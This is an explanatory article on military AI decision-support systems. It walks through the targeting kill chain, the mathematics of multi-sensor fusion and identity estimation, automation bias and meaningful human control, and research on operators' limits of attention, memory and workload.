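# Military AI decision support and the operator who must combine many sensor streams

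## From sensor to strike: what the operator sees and decides

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or courses of action, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used computer aids for such work for decades. Older systems follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. For example, they calculate how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often find it hard to trace how they reach an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by what they produce. Some organise and describe past data, some predict, and some recommend what to do, but many combine these functions.

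Commanders want the software because they must absorb a lot of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of that information arrives in sensor streams, which are continuous flows of data from single sources such as a radar, a video feed or a data link (a radio network that units use to share what they have found). Commanders also receive written reports.

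An operator is anyone who works with the system in the chain that leads to an attack, such as a radar technician, an image analyst or a soldier at a launch console. The commander is the officer who approves the attack.

### One aircraft, six steps

US and NATO doctrine divides the path from first detection to attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list the inputs and required outputs of each step in their targeting manual. Suppose, for example, that an unidentified aircraft is flying towards an airbase. The base is defended by a battery of Patriot, a mobile missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles.

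In the find step, the battery's radar receives an echo. Software groups successive echoes that could come from the same object and opens a track, which is the system's running record of that object's position, movement and presumed identity. The operator sees a symbol on a screen that, for the moment, means "unknown". Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, an unknown detection stays in this step and the sensors keep collecting data. If staff conclude that the object is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

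Fixing an object means establishing what it is and where it is, precisely enough for a weapon. For this the operator needs more than radar. Another source is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that does not answer may still be friendly, because its transponder may have failed or its crew may have set the wrong code. The Joint Chiefs therefore list IFF as only one means of positive identification, along with visual recognition, receivers that pick up an object's own emissions, and techniques that recognise an aircraft without its cooperation. The query itself also still needs work. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, described a Patriot upgrade after trials in 2017 whose aims included a better IFF interrogator and better combat identification.

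Data fusion software then combines data from several sources into one estimate of what is there. In the example, the software merges the radar echo, the unanswered IFF query and a report from a neighbouring unit into a single symbol on the operator's screen. The symbol is far easier to read than three separate streams, but an operator who looks only at the symbol cannot tell which source it is based on.

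Operators must identify an object before anyone may fire on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes three levels of combat identification. At the first, operators establish whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, and at the second, what type of aircraft it is. At the third, they establish the pilot's intent when they can, for example from the aircraft's course relative to friendly forces. Intent is by far the hardest to infer from sensor data. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data. Software can forecast well where the aircraft will be in thirty seconds, but it cannot forecast as reliably whether the pilot means to attack or is lost. The two predictions may nevertheless look alike on the operator's screen.

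During the track step, operators keep sensors on the aircraft so that its record stays continuous, and they update their estimate of how much longer they can attack it. If they lose it, say behind a ridge, they probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. When an echo reappears, a person or a program must judge whether it comes from the same aircraft. A wrong match would give one aircraft the identity of another.

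Throughout, the operator is trying to maintain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Other aircraft, radio traffic and requests for reports each add to the operator's cognitive load, which is the demand a task makes on limited attention and working memory.

In the next step, which doctrine calls "target", people decide whether to attack and with what. They check the aircraft against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. They estimate the harm to civilians, look for friendly forces in the way and choose a weapon. The Air Force publication warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements, and advises staff to work on several in parallel. Software also helps with this step. The US Army's IBCS, a newer command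 system, connects radars and launchers and picks out the sensors and weapons that best suit an engagement, according to GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech whose staff have worked on it for about twenty years.

Who approves an attack depends on the target. For missions planned in advance, authority normally passes to the crew operating the weapon. For targets that come up during the day, Air Force doctrine would give it to the command post that has the best information and can speak directly to the crew. Some sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander.

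In the engage step, the order goes to the launcher crew, who must receive and understand it. The Joint Chiefs require identification to continue throughout the engagement in case something changes. In the assess step, sensors and analysts check whether the missile hit and whether a second attack is necessary.

In practice, these steps overlap, and staff go back to earlier ones. When a single drone both detects the target and carries the weapon, find and fix can be almost one step, and approval may take much less coordination.

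### Days for a planned target, minutes or seconds in air defence

The six steps apply to every target, but the time available for them varies greatly. Planned attacks go through a longer staff process, the joint targeting cycle, which *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) summarises in six phases. Commanders define their objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets, analyse which weapons could achieve the desired effect, and assign forces. Units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The six steps, from find to assess, take place within the mission phase. For a planned target, much of this work only confirms earlier decisions, or leads to a change or cancellation.

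US air forces follow a daily order that lists 24 hours of missions. Preparing one order usually takes 72 to 96 hours, so about five are at different stages at any time. An analyst who doubts that a building is what the target file describes has time to request another image or ask a colleague.

Operators cannot wait that long when a target appears after the order has gone out. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) says aircraft can strike within minutes of new information, and calls it a misperception that they need three or four days' notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes a case from Afghanistan in which a US controller on the ground saw Taliban troops and tanks massed on a ridge and measured their position with a laser range finder. He sent the coordinates to the command centre, which passed them to a B-52 bomber. The bombs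 hit 19 minutes after the process began, though it helped that the target was in plain view. But Air Force doctrine accepts that quick attacks leave less time for coordination and for details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, which can increase the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

In air defence, the time available to decide depends on how fast the object is approaching and how far away it is detected. An airliner or a bomber at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute. If the Patriot radar first detects it 100 kilometres away, the crew have less than seven minutes to find, fix, track and decide before it is overhead. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and first appears 30 kilometres from a ship leaves 100 seconds, which is too short to request another image.

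This pressure explains why militaries allowed some defensive weapons to act without waiting for a person's approval. An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons permitted human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles, but only against attacks that were time-critical or large enough to saturate the defence. The weapons could not select people as targets.

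### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support system leaves the attack to a person. The Congressional Research Service points out that states have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so even an old weapon can qualify as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s.

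A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a "human on the loop" if it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.

Patriot offers both arrangements. The U.S. Army (2016) manual, whose text dates from 1987, describes semi-automatic and automatic modes for engagement, and automatic and manual modes for identification. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the semi-automatic mode still kept the operator firmly in the loop, whereas the automatic mode was a significant jump. If the crew watching the unidentified aircraft does nothing, the missile stays on its launcher in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it launches once the software has classed the aircraft as a threat that meets its criteria for firing, unless somebody intervenes in time.

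The current US directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further input, and it expressly includes weapons that a human on the loop can override (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the directive kept the 2012 definition except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator". The wording may change again. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

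In principle, a system is decision support if a person decides on the attack and autonomous if the weapon does. The distinction is much less clear when the person approves what software has already chosen.

Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly gathered records from Pakistan's mobile-phone network and used machine learning to score people by their calls, contacts and journeys. A high score marked someone as a suspected courier for a terrorist group. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the scores informed drone strikes and other operations, although they were probably only part of how people identified targets. Skynet was by definition decision support, since it could not attack anyone itself. But it sifted millions of records, too many for analysts to read by hand. An official could reject a name from the top of the list, but could hardly repeat the search that produced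 it or notice who should have been there instead.

Dorsey argues that people have worried too little about decision support because they assume a human check will catch its errors. She says recent conflicts show a risk that such systems will take over the selection and even the nomination of targets, and she relies on reports of machine-made target lists in Gaza. The Maven Smart System, an American platform that marks possible targets in imagery and other data, raises the same concern. Nadibaidze and her co-authors warn that the person may become a "rubber stamp".

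The line between in the loop and on the loop blurs in a similar way. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out an entire mission while a person supervises. But in practice, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security, a person makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has identified a possible target. Requiring that consent changes the drone's category from on the loop to in the loop. CNAS (2021) lists tasks that software may perform around this decision, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking them and timing the shot. An operator who consents within seconds to whatever the drone has found is formally in the loop, but may contribute no more than a supervisor who watches and lets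 the drone proceed.

In both cases, it matters how well the person can judge the software's choice, and they can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on wrong advice, as when a Patriot operator fires on an airliner because the software labels it hostile. It can also lead to an error of omission, which is failing to act, as when the operator lets an attacking aircraft through because the software gives no alert. Algorithm aversion is relying on automated advice less than its accuracy warrants, as when a crew dismisses a correct alarm after a week of false ones.

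Calibrated reliance lies between these and means relying on advice as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. This is hard to achieve at a console because the operator needs some reason to trust or doubt the label, but nearly everything the operator knows about the aircraft has come through the same radar, fusion software and screen as the label. Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. It runs into the same difficulty, because a person who depends on software to see the battlefield may be unable to judge whether the software is right.

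## How software combines several sensors into one picture

The label beside an approaching aircraft is the result of a series of calculations that the operator does not see. Software first converts the data from every sensor to a common time reference and coordinate system. It then groups reports that appear to concern the same object, estimates the object's position and motion, and classifies it. Some systems also estimate how dangerous it is.

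Engineers usually describe this work with the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Department of Defense body that set up a data fusion group in the 1980s. *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness* (Hall, 2012) lists six levels. The right-hand column applies them to the unidentified aircraft near the Patriot battery.

| Level | Task | Example |
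|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prepare the raw data | Software separates a radar echo from noise |
| 1 | Estimate an object's position, characteristics and identity | It opens a track 10 km away and marks it "unknown" |
| 2 | Work out how objects relate to each other and their surroundings | The aircraft is alone and outside the civil air routes |
| 3 | Project the situation forward and estimate the threat | It could be over the base in 40 seconds |
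| 4 | Improve the process itself | Software points a second sensor at the aircraft |
| 5 | Fit the output to the user | The display highlights the track |

Hall warns that the levels interleave and overlap in real systems, even though they are numbered like a sequence. A threat estimate at Level 3 may trigger another sensor observation, which then changes the track at Level 1. In *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint that draws on a catalogue of 1,647 fusion methods, Passmore blames the numbering for decades of confusion. Military engineers use "Level 2" to mean situation assessment, but many image fusion specialists use it to mean combining features that software has extracted from pictures.

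### Aligning clocks and coordinates

Two sensors seldom observe an aircraft from the same place at the same instant. A radar measures distance and bearing from its antenna, while a data link may supply latitude and longitude. Software converts both into one coordinate system, and any error in a sensor's own position or heading carries over into the result. If a crew set their radar's north one degree wrong, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears about 1.7 kilometres from its true position.

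Software also has to adjust every reading to a common time before comparing them. Suppose the radar puts the approaching aircraft at 10.0 kilometres and a second sensor puts it at 10.4. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres a second, so if the second reading is 1.6 seconds older, the aircraft's movement accounts for the whole difference.

Software needs time stamps to combine sensor reports, but sensors often do not supply them. *Data Fusion for the Apache Longbow* (Jameson, Stoneking and colleagues, 2005) describes software that Lockheed Martin engineers built for a US Army attack helicopter. Only two of its nine data sources gave the time of detection, and only one gave the uncertainty of a position. The engineers had to treat the time a report arrived as the time of measurement. They also gave each sensor a default error after talking to pilots and other engineers.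 Every later calculation uses those default errors, so a position that looks precise may depend on an educated guess.

### Deciding which reports belong to the same object

Now suppose both readings come from the same moment. To decide whether 10.0 and 10.4 kilometres describe one aircraft or two, the software compares the difference with the sensors' normal errors. Engineers express those errors as a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value. The standard deviation is 0.1 kilometres for the radar and 0.3 kilometres for the second sensor.

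For a single measured quantity, the distance test is

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ is the position of the track, x₂ is the position in the new report, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a gap in units of expected error. Here d² is 0.16 divided by 0.10, or 1.6.

Engineers set a limit, called a gate, and the software considers a match only if d² falls within it. For one measured quantity, a limit of 3.84 admits 95% of true matches and, by design, rejects the other 5%. The two readings pass this limit. A wider gate would reject fewer true matches but let in more reports from other objects.

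Real trackers compare several quantities at once and use the general form

d² = vᵀS⁻¹v

where v is a column listing the difference in each quantity and vᵀ is the same list written as a row. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how widely each difference should spread and how far the errors rise and fall together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse.

In a crowded sky, several reports may fall within the gates of several tracks, and trackers handle this in different ways. A nearest-neighbour tracker gives each track the closest report. A probabilistic tracker uses all the plausible reports and weights each by the chance that it belongs to the track. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps several possible pairings until later data favour one of them, which helps when aircraft cross paths but takes far more computing. The Apache software scored how well each report matched each track in position and vehicle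 type, then picked the best overall set of pairs.

The Mahalanobis distance can rank a vague report as closer to a track than a precise report that is actually nearer, a known flaw that *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) describes. Suppose a precise report lies 0.2 kilometres from the track with a combined standard deviation of 0.1, and a vague report lies 0.6 kilometres away with a combined standard deviation of 0.5. Their d² values are 4 and 1.44, so a nearest-neighbour tracker would choose the vague report. The paper derives a different measure from the probabilities of the possible pairings.

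### Estimating position and movement

Once the software has matched the two readings, it averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. The weight is one divided by the variance, and the variance is the standard deviation squared:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x is the combined position and σ its standard deviation. The radar's weight is 1/0.01, or 100, and the second sensor's is 1/0.09, or about 11. The combined position is 10.04 kilometres, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The second sensor shifted the answer by 40 metres and made it only slightly more precise. A second radar as good as the first would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.071.

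The second formula contains σ₁ and σ₂ but neither of the readings. The standard deviation would still be 0.095 if the second sensor had read 10.0 kilometres, in perfect agreement with the first, or 10.6 kilometres, which would only just have passed the gate. The operator therefore cannot tell from the stated precision how well the sensors agreed.

Most trackers follow a moving object by repeating this weighting in a procedure called a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be from its last position and velocity, and increases the uncertainty because the object may have turned or changed speed. When a matching report arrives, the filter combines it with the prediction using the same weighting. Hall lists erratic manoeuvres, many objects close together and weak signals among the conditions that make tracking hard.

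Fusion can also produce information that no single reading contains. The Apache carried a receiver that showed the direction of an enemy radar but not its distance. As the helicopter moved, the software used the intersection of successive bearings to mark a long, narrow area where the radar must lie. Further bearings shrank that area. Pilots who tried this in a simulator called it "phenomenal". Jameson and colleagues add that the method worked well for a single radar with precise bearings but still needed work for several radars close together.

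### Judging identity

Some identity evidence narrows a list. If one sensor classes a vehicle as tracked and another as air defence, the Apache software concludes that it is a tracked air-defence vehicle, which in the engineers' example leaves four possible types. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a matter of probability, and software can estimate it with Bayes' rule:

P(H|S) = P(S|H) × P(H) / [P(S|H) × P(H) + P(S|F) × P(F)]

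H means that the aircraft is hostile, F that it is friendly, and S that it does not answer the IFF query. The vertical bar means "given", so P(H|S) is the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile. P(H) and P(F) are the prior chances, before anyone sends the query.

Suppose that 20% of aircraft in the area are hostile, and that 98% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones stay silent. Out of 1,000 aircraft, 200 are hostile, and 196 of those are silent. The other 800 are friendly, and 40 of those are silent. So 196 of the 236 silent aircraft, or about 83%, are hostile.

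If a fault leaves half of the friendly aircraft silent, there are still 196 silent hostile aircraft but now 400 silent friendly ones, and the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile falls to about 33%. An operator who knows of the fault should therefore treat a silent aircraft as probably friendly. Without that knowledge, the operator has good reason to think it hostile, and software that still uses the old 5% will also rate it as probably hostile. Such mistakes can lead to friendly fire, as when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American fighters in December 2024.

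The prior matters too. If only 5% of the aircraft are hostile and the IFF equipment works normally, an aircraft's failure to reply raises the chance that it is hostile to about 51%, not 83%. Staff who set the prior for a day of heavy fighting and leave it unchanged when airliners return will see too many aircraft labelled hostile.

Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how a NATO-standard process combines many sources. Each source has a table showing how often it gives each output for each kind of object. The process converts these into a common set of categories, checks the sources for contradictions, multiplies their probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. Engineers can prepare different tables for different conditions, such as a jammed radar, but a person or monitoring program has to notice the condition before the right table can help.

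The software then converts the probability into a label such as "suspect" or "hostile". It uses a table that lists how bad each wrong label would be, called its loss. It multiplies each loss by the probability of that error and recommends the label with the lowest total. Suppose staff consider it ten times as bad to call a friendly aircraft hostile as to miss a hostile one. At an 83% probability that an aircraft is hostile, calling it hostile has an expected loss of 0.17 × 10, or 1.7, while withholding the label has an expected loss of 0.83, so the software recommends a milder label. If the alert level rises and staff reduce the ratio from ten to four, the expected loss of "hostile" falls to 0.68 and the software recommends that label instead.

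Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, argued that such calculations improve on verbal rules, such as engaging only if one sensor indicates hostile and no other indicates friend. In his example, four sources could produce 54 combinations of outputs, far more than a short rule can treat sensibly. He ranked the combinations by how much more often a hostile aircraft would produce them than a friendly one, then set the threshold for the hostile label according to how serious each kind of error would be. The calculation makes the trade-off between errors explicit, but people still have to decide how serious each kind is.

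### Assessing the threat

Threat assessment covers how objects relate to each other and what could happen next. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places analysis of how enemy forces are organised at Level 2, and assessment of threats and possible courses of action at Level 3. Software can calculate when the single aircraft near the airbase will come within range of the base, whether it is descending and whether it is flying with others.

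Software is still weak at inferring a pilot's intent. Hall judged in 2012 that very few models could predict anything beyond physical motion. A lost airliner and an attacking bomber could therefore get the same threat score if both fly straight at the base and stay silent.

### How fusion goes wrong

In the position example, the software could also mistake two aircraft for one. If one aircraft were at 10.0 kilometres and another at 10.4, the readings would be the same. They would pass the same gate, and the operator would see one aircraft at 10.04 kilometres. If one of the two is a friendly fighter that answers the IFF query, the software may attach its reply to the merged track and so label both aircraft friendly.

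The opposite error splits one object into two. A clock or heading error can push a true report outside the gate, and many trackers then open a new track. An airliner might then appear twice, once correctly identified and once as an unknown aircraft that never answers a query because it does not exist. Pilots who tested the Apache software especially wanted to know exactly how many targets were present.

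Old data make wrong matches more likely. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) explains that a track without recent corrections gets a larger matching region because the car's position is less certain. The same holds for aircraft. If a track's uncertainty has grown from 0.1 to 1 kilometre and the second sensor detects a different aircraft 2 kilometres away, d² is 3.7, just inside the gate. With a fresh track, d² would have been 40 and the software would have rejected the match.

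Designers must also decide when to remove an old track. The Apache software let radar tracks expire after about 30 seconds, because pilots no longer trusted them after that. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels half a kilometre in that time. The software never dropped targets from sensors that were likely to report them only once, because pilots mostly assumed those targets were stationary. In a related version for commanders, the engineers kept a target on the display during an attack even if no data had arrived for several minutes. This keeps the symbol from vanishing when the commander most needs it, but the target may have moved.

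All of these formulas assume that errors are accidental, but an opponent can cause them deliberately. Bodenmüller gives the example of AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. Software can read a ship's country of registration from three digits of its broadcast number and infer whether the ship is friendly. But AIS messages are easy to fake, so the software may misjudge the allegiance of a ship that sends a false number. Even an excellent radar fix confirming the ship's position would not correct its identity.

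### One report counted twice

The weighting formula and the multiplication of probabilities both assume that the sources' errors are independent. In military networks, they often are not. Suppose the Patriot battery sends its radar reading to a neighbouring unit, which sends it back over a data link as part of its own picture. If the battery's software treats the returned reading as new, the standard deviation it calculates in the position example falls from 0.095 to 0.069 kilometres without any new measurement.

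Counting the same report twice distorts the identity estimate more. One unanswered IFF query raised the estimated chance that the aircraft was hostile from 20% to 83%. If the neighbour sends that result back and the software counts it again, the estimate rises to 99%. Even a separate query by the neighbour would add little evidence, because a broken transponder doesn't answer any unit.

Ralston noted that information on a command network may come from earlier sightings or IFF attempts, but for simplicity he assumed that the overlap was negligible. His invented figures show how much that assumption can matter. An IFF query may get no reply, while neither an observer nor a system that recognises aircraft types can identify the aircraft, and the network lists it as unknown. By his figures, a hostile aircraft produces this combination about 7.4 times as often as a friendly one. With a prior of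 20%, these four inconclusive results raise the chance that the aircraft is hostile to 65%. If the network's "unknown" merely repeats the failed IFF query and so should not count, the chance is 38%.

The receiving unit often cannot tell what evidence a report is based on because, as Bodenmüller explains, data links such as NATO's Link 16 normally pass on only the final identity. He would rather have units exchange the probabilities from each source. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call the repeated use of shared information "data incest" and say that keeping track of it is often cumbersome or impossible. If two computers pass one estimate back and forth and treat it as new each time, the weighting formula shrinks the stated error towards zero. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes the same fault in newer designs, where software agents that search an area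 together become overconfident when they treat each other's messages as fresh evidence.

One remedy is covariance intersection, a cautious way to combine estimates whose overlap nobody knows. For a single quantity it is

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two estimates. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the case of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary weighting gives 0.5, which is right if they are independent and unjustified if they are copies. Covariance intersection gives 1 whatever the value of ω, so a copy adds no false precision.

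This caution can discard useful information. In the position example, the error is smallest when ω is set to 1 for the radar, which ignores the second sensor altogether and gives 10.0 kilometres with a standard deviation of 0.1. Little is lost here, but with two equally good and truly independent radars, the method would lose the whole benefit of the second one.

### What learned methods add, and where they break

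In the methods so far, engineers write down the rules and the error figures. Learned methods extract some of them from data, which is attractive when nobody knows how the errors of two sensors are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites one such method, IFNet, which learns the weights for combining measurements in such cases. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes newer robots that go further and use a single model to turn sensor data directly into actions or decisions. If such a robot makes a mistake, there may be no separate matching step for an engineer to inspect.

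Learned recognition also needs examples. Hall listed scarce training data as a weakness, along with a loose connection between what sensors can observe and what an object is. Armed forces are likely to have few recordings of an opponent's newest aircraft or of a trick the opponent has not yet used.

Language models can combine written reports, which older fusion software handled badly. Hall gave the example of an observer saying that a man is near a car, which is hard to turn into numbers. A language model can read such a sentence alongside others, but it can also count one source several times, so developers often instruct it to count each source once.

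Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on four models. Each test had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated across reports from the same source and gave the models the figures, so the exact answer could be calculated for all 2,976 cases. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and as one if they are copies.

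When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases. Their average squared error rose by 0.044 because they discarded good evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases and became more accurate. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were copies. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the instruction would have ranked them in the wrong order.

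These were artificial puzzles with the error rates given in the prompt. Real intelligence reports do not include figures for how strongly they correlate with one another, so a model would also have to estimate that. Shao and colleagues also cite work by Zhou and Lu on image recognition, in which a second source could contradict the first answer. Always accepting the second source's answer replaced a correct answer in 18% to 46% of the conflicts. Adding a learned source can therefore make the result worse if the software accepts its answers too readily.

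### What one symbol hides

Operators have good reasons to want a single symbol for each target. Before the Apache software was introduced, a target found by two sensors could appear as two symbols, and each radar scan erased the results of the previous one. Pilots welcomed the cleaner display, which also takes less of their limited attention. But the single symbol omits much of the information they would need to judge whether it might be wrong.

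Two tracks can have identical hostile symbols but different evidence behind them. For one, the radar updated the position a second ago, and an observer and a separate sensor each recognised the aircraft type. The other depends on a 25-second-old echo and one unanswered IFF query, which was counted twice because a report of it came back over a data link. Unless the display shows the age and source of the data, the operator cannot tell which label deserves more trust. A symbol at 10.04 kilometres also looks equally exact whether the standard deviation is 0.095 kilometres or 2 kilometres.

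Designers can restore some of this information. Apache pilots found that an "unknown" meant different things depending on which sensor had reported it, so engineers changed the software to keep the sensor's own symbol on any track from a single sensor. The identification process that Bodenmüller describes tests each pair of sources for contradictions and can show the results to the operator. The operator could then see, for example, that an aircraft labeled hostile also has a strong friendly indication from another source.

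A label can change even when the evidence has not. Bodenmüller's process uses a different table of losses when the situation moves from peace to tension, so the same aircraft, still at 83%, may change from suspect to hostile. An operator who sees only the new symbol could easily think a sensor had detected something new.

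## Why many streams overload a person

An operator who doubts a fused symbol can check the radar screen, video, radio, chat window and written reports behind it. But people can watch, hear and remember only a little at once, and psychologists have measured these limits separately since the 1940s.

### Limits of attention and memory

People who concentrate on one thing often miss something obvious beside it. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked 192 observers to count passes in a short video of people playing with basketballs. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds, and 46% of the observers did not notice. Expertise does little to prevent this. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules in lung scans to which they had added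 a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Moving between tasks also takes time. In Rogers and Monsell's *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), participants saw a letter and a digit together. They judged whether the digit was odd or even for two turns, then whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant for the next two, and kept alternating. They always knew when the switch was coming, yet their first answer after it took roughly a fifth of a second longer. More time to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it. These tasks were trivial, whereas an operator who turns from a radar screen to a chat window must also find the right message and remember why it mattered.

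Working memory holds about four simple items. In Luck and Vogel's *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions* (1997), people saw coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then, after a blank screen lasting nine tenths of a second, saw them again, sometimes with one colour changed. They detected the change almost perfectly with up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve. Memories also fade quickly when something else needs attention. In Peterson and Peterson's *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items* (1959), students heard three consonants and then counted backwards aloud. They recalled about 80% of the triplets after 3 seconds and fewer than 10% after 18 seconds. An operator who hears a grid reference and then has to answer a radio call faces a similar problem, although the operator can write the reference down.

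Two tasks interfere more when they need the same sense. Brooks (1968), in *Spatial and Verbal Components of the Act of Recall*, had people picture a block letter from memory and go round its corners, judging whether each was at the top or bottom. They took about 11 seconds when they answered aloud and 28 seconds when they had to look at a page and point to the answers. When they worked from a memorised sentence instead, pointing was faster, at about 10 seconds against 14 for speaking. Pointing was slow only when the main task was also visual. Compared with another window, a spoken alert may disturb someone watching video less, but it will disturb someone listening to the radio more.

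Operators also miss signals during quiet periods. Mackworth (1948) studied this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, after wartime radar operators had missed echoes on long watches. His participants watched a pointer that moved one step a second and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

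Finally, people hold on to their first interpretation. In *Interference in Visual Recognition*, Bruner and Potter (1964) showed people pictures that slowly came into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the later people recognised it, partly because they had to give up wrong guesses first. People also tend to look for evidence that fits their guess. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triplets. Only six named the correct rule, any three rising numbers, without first announcing a wrong one. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only triplets like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and won't discover that the rule is broader.

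Most of these participants were untrained and had nothing at stake, so the exact figures do not apply to a military crew. Crews also divide the work among several people, although talking to each other then takes attention.

### How load damages situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, divided situation awareness into three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). These levels describe what a person knows, so they are separate from the numbered levels of data fusion.

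Level 1 is perception. Under load, the operator looks at fewer displays or looks without noticing, as the radiologists did. Level 2 is understanding. An operator may see that an aircraft is climbing and hear that an airliner took off late, but can connect the two facts only while remembering both. Level 3 is anticipation. The operator has to keep the current picture in mind while working out how it will change, which leaves little mental capacity for anything else.

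Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, sorted 262 situation awareness errors from incident reports in a US aviation safety database. About 76% were failures to perceive something, 20% were failures to understand it and 3% were failures to anticipate. In 35% of the errors, the information was available but the person did not observe it. These figures probably understate failures to understand and anticipate, because people who misjudge a situation may never find out and so never report it, and because people who missed the information had no chance to misunderstand it.

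### Measuring cognitive load

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire by Hart and Staveland (1988). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance, their effort and their frustration, each from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of these scales, they pick the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight.

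Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 90, effort 70, frustration 50, performance 40 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 1,110 divided by 15, or 74. No fixed score marks the point of danger, and two operators may rate the same workload differently, one at 74 and the other at 60. Because people answer afterwards, the score for a quiet hour can also miss two frantic minutes. A crew that is sure of a wrong interpretation may report low workload because everything seems to fit.

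Another method adds a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on. The slower the response, the less spare capacity the main task leaves. But the extra task adds load, which rules it out in combat. A light also mostly tests spare visual attention, so it may miss the load on someone struggling to follow three radio channels.

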